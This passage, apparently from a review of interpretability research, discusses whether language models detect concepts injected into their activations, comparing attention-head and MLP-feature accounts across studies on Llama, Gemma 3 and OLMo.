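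They then injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how this changed each head's attention from the end of the prompt. In layer 3, all 32 heads showed their largest increase at the injected sentence on every trial. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 59% identified that sentence more often than chance by this measure. The researchers also converted the model's state at each layer into a provisional answer, which was right only 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. So on many trials, the attention of dozens of heads had already increased most at the injected sentence while the provisional answer was still wrong.

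But "registered" may overstate the result. The researchers found the increase by subtracting each head's attention in a clean run from its attention in the injected run, and the model has no clean run to compare against. Suppose a head normally gives sentence 1 half its attention and sentence 4 a tenth, and an injection raises sentence 4's share to a fifth. The researchers can see that sentence 4 gained the most, but a downstream consumer receives an output still dominated by sentence 1, so the information exists but perhaps not in a form the consumer can use.

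Hahami and colleagues think late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because the disturbance fades as later layers process it. They infer that the heads would register a late injection, but they measured them only after an early one. Zou and colleagues' results for the same model suggest a more specific explanation. They found Llama's gate heads in layers 13–16 and its router head in layer 17, so those heads have already run when the injection comes at layer 17 or 20. This wouldn't explain why injections at layer 11 also fail, unless the information needs several layers to reach a place where these heads can read it. The two tasks may also depend on different heads.

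Rubin and colleagues found a clearer case of information that a model carries but does not use when they followed OLMo 3 32B through training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe at the end of the prompt identified the injected sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe scored 37% even before any training, apparently because attention between positions spreads some trace of an injection whatever the weights are. Decoding an injection's location is therefore very weak evidence of self-monitoring.

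A test that looks at only one kind of report can also miss a consumer. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether their computation had changed, and their answers were no better than chance. Probes on two of the models detected the interventions with 75% and 96% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). Some part of the network was therefore using information about the intervention, or something correlated with it, even though the yes-or-no answer never changed.

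### Heads or MLP features?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* seems to conflict with the discovery of small groups of heads, because it traced detection in Gemma 3 27B mainly to MLP features and found no critical head. Macar and colleagues tested whether the output of each of the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer helped a probe tell detected concepts from undetected ones. The probe's accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

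Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Macar and colleagues used Lindsey's procedure, in which the injection normally continues as the model answers. The altered state is therefore already present where the answer begins, and an MLP there can respond to it without relying on attention. When the injection is confined to a word earlier in the prompt, an attention head has to carry the information forward. A yes-or-no question also doesn't require the model to select a position, so the model may not need a router head.

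The methods also differ. Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, as some do in GPT-2. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 32 heads together, across several layers. When they tested heads individually, only the router heads stood out, so that test alone would have missed most of the gate heads. The single-head test in Gemma 3 27B might have missed a similar group.

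Depth may also matter. The gate heads in Gemma 3 12B are between 44% and 58% of the way through the network, while the main injections in Gemma 3 27B were at about 60%. If the larger model has similar heads at similar depths, they would have run before the injection. But Macar and colleagues got much the same result with injections at layer 29, about 47% of the way through, so depth is at most part of the explanation.

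The two accounts could describe successive steps. Heads might carry information about an injection to the end of the prompt, where MLP features turn it into an answer. Both studies use "gate", but the MLP gates are the features that favour "No", not heads. To test this, researchers could inject a concept at an earlier word in Gemma 3 27B, find a group of gate heads, and copy their outputs into a clean run. If the MLP gates became less active, the heads would be supplying their input. Zou and colleagues did not study how MLPs process the signal, so their experiments don't show that heads produce the answer on their own.

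### Applying the tests

The injected state does well on the information test if the property being tested is that someone has altered it. The use test is harder to apply because an injection changes a state's strength, direction and apparent subject at once. Moving the injection moves the answer while the text stays the same, but this doesn't show which property the answer depends on. The alignment result suggests that the heads respond to the direction of the change, which is different from detecting that the state was changed.

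The location task has the same weakness on the success test as the detection task, since nothing in training rewarded these heads for finding injections. Fornasiere and colleagues note that their models were also trained without dropout or added noise, according to the developers' reports. They also found that the base version of OLMo could already locate disturbances, so training on ordinary text seems enough to produce the ability.

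Finding an item in a list and reporting its label is useful for predicting text. Zou and colleagues compare the router heads to heads that retrieve facts from a long document. If the router heads usually do this kind of retrieval, an injection may make one entry look like the one the question asks for. The heads would then report the correct location because of a retrieval error, as the carriers in Gemma 3 27B may do. A self-directed function is more plausible in a model that Ferrara describes, which was trained to report interventions and identified them almost perfectly in new directions. Researchers would still have to find out which of its components read the altered state.

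The same-state test raises a more specific problem because the router heads mostly attend to the token after the injected word, not to the word itself. This next token is usually the word "TOKEN" at the start of the next entry. The injection does not directly change that token, so any trace of it there must have arrived through earlier attention heads. Similarly, in the experiments on confidence, the newline after an answer stored information about the answer.

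The router heads therefore seem to consume a further state, not the injected one. This further state might represent that the previous entry is unusual, which would make it a higher-order state. Or it might be only a copy of the concept, in which case it need not represent anything about the network. In either case, the injected state would not be the router heads' input, so it would not represent itself in that way.

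A component in an earlier layer must have read the injected state directly, but Zou and colleagues did not identify it. Researchers could look for it by blocking the next token from attending to the injected word, while still letting the end of the prompt attend to it. If the model could still name the position, some other head would be reading the injected state or passing it on by another route. If it could not, researchers would next examine the heads that write to the next token and test whether they describe the previous state or just copy it.
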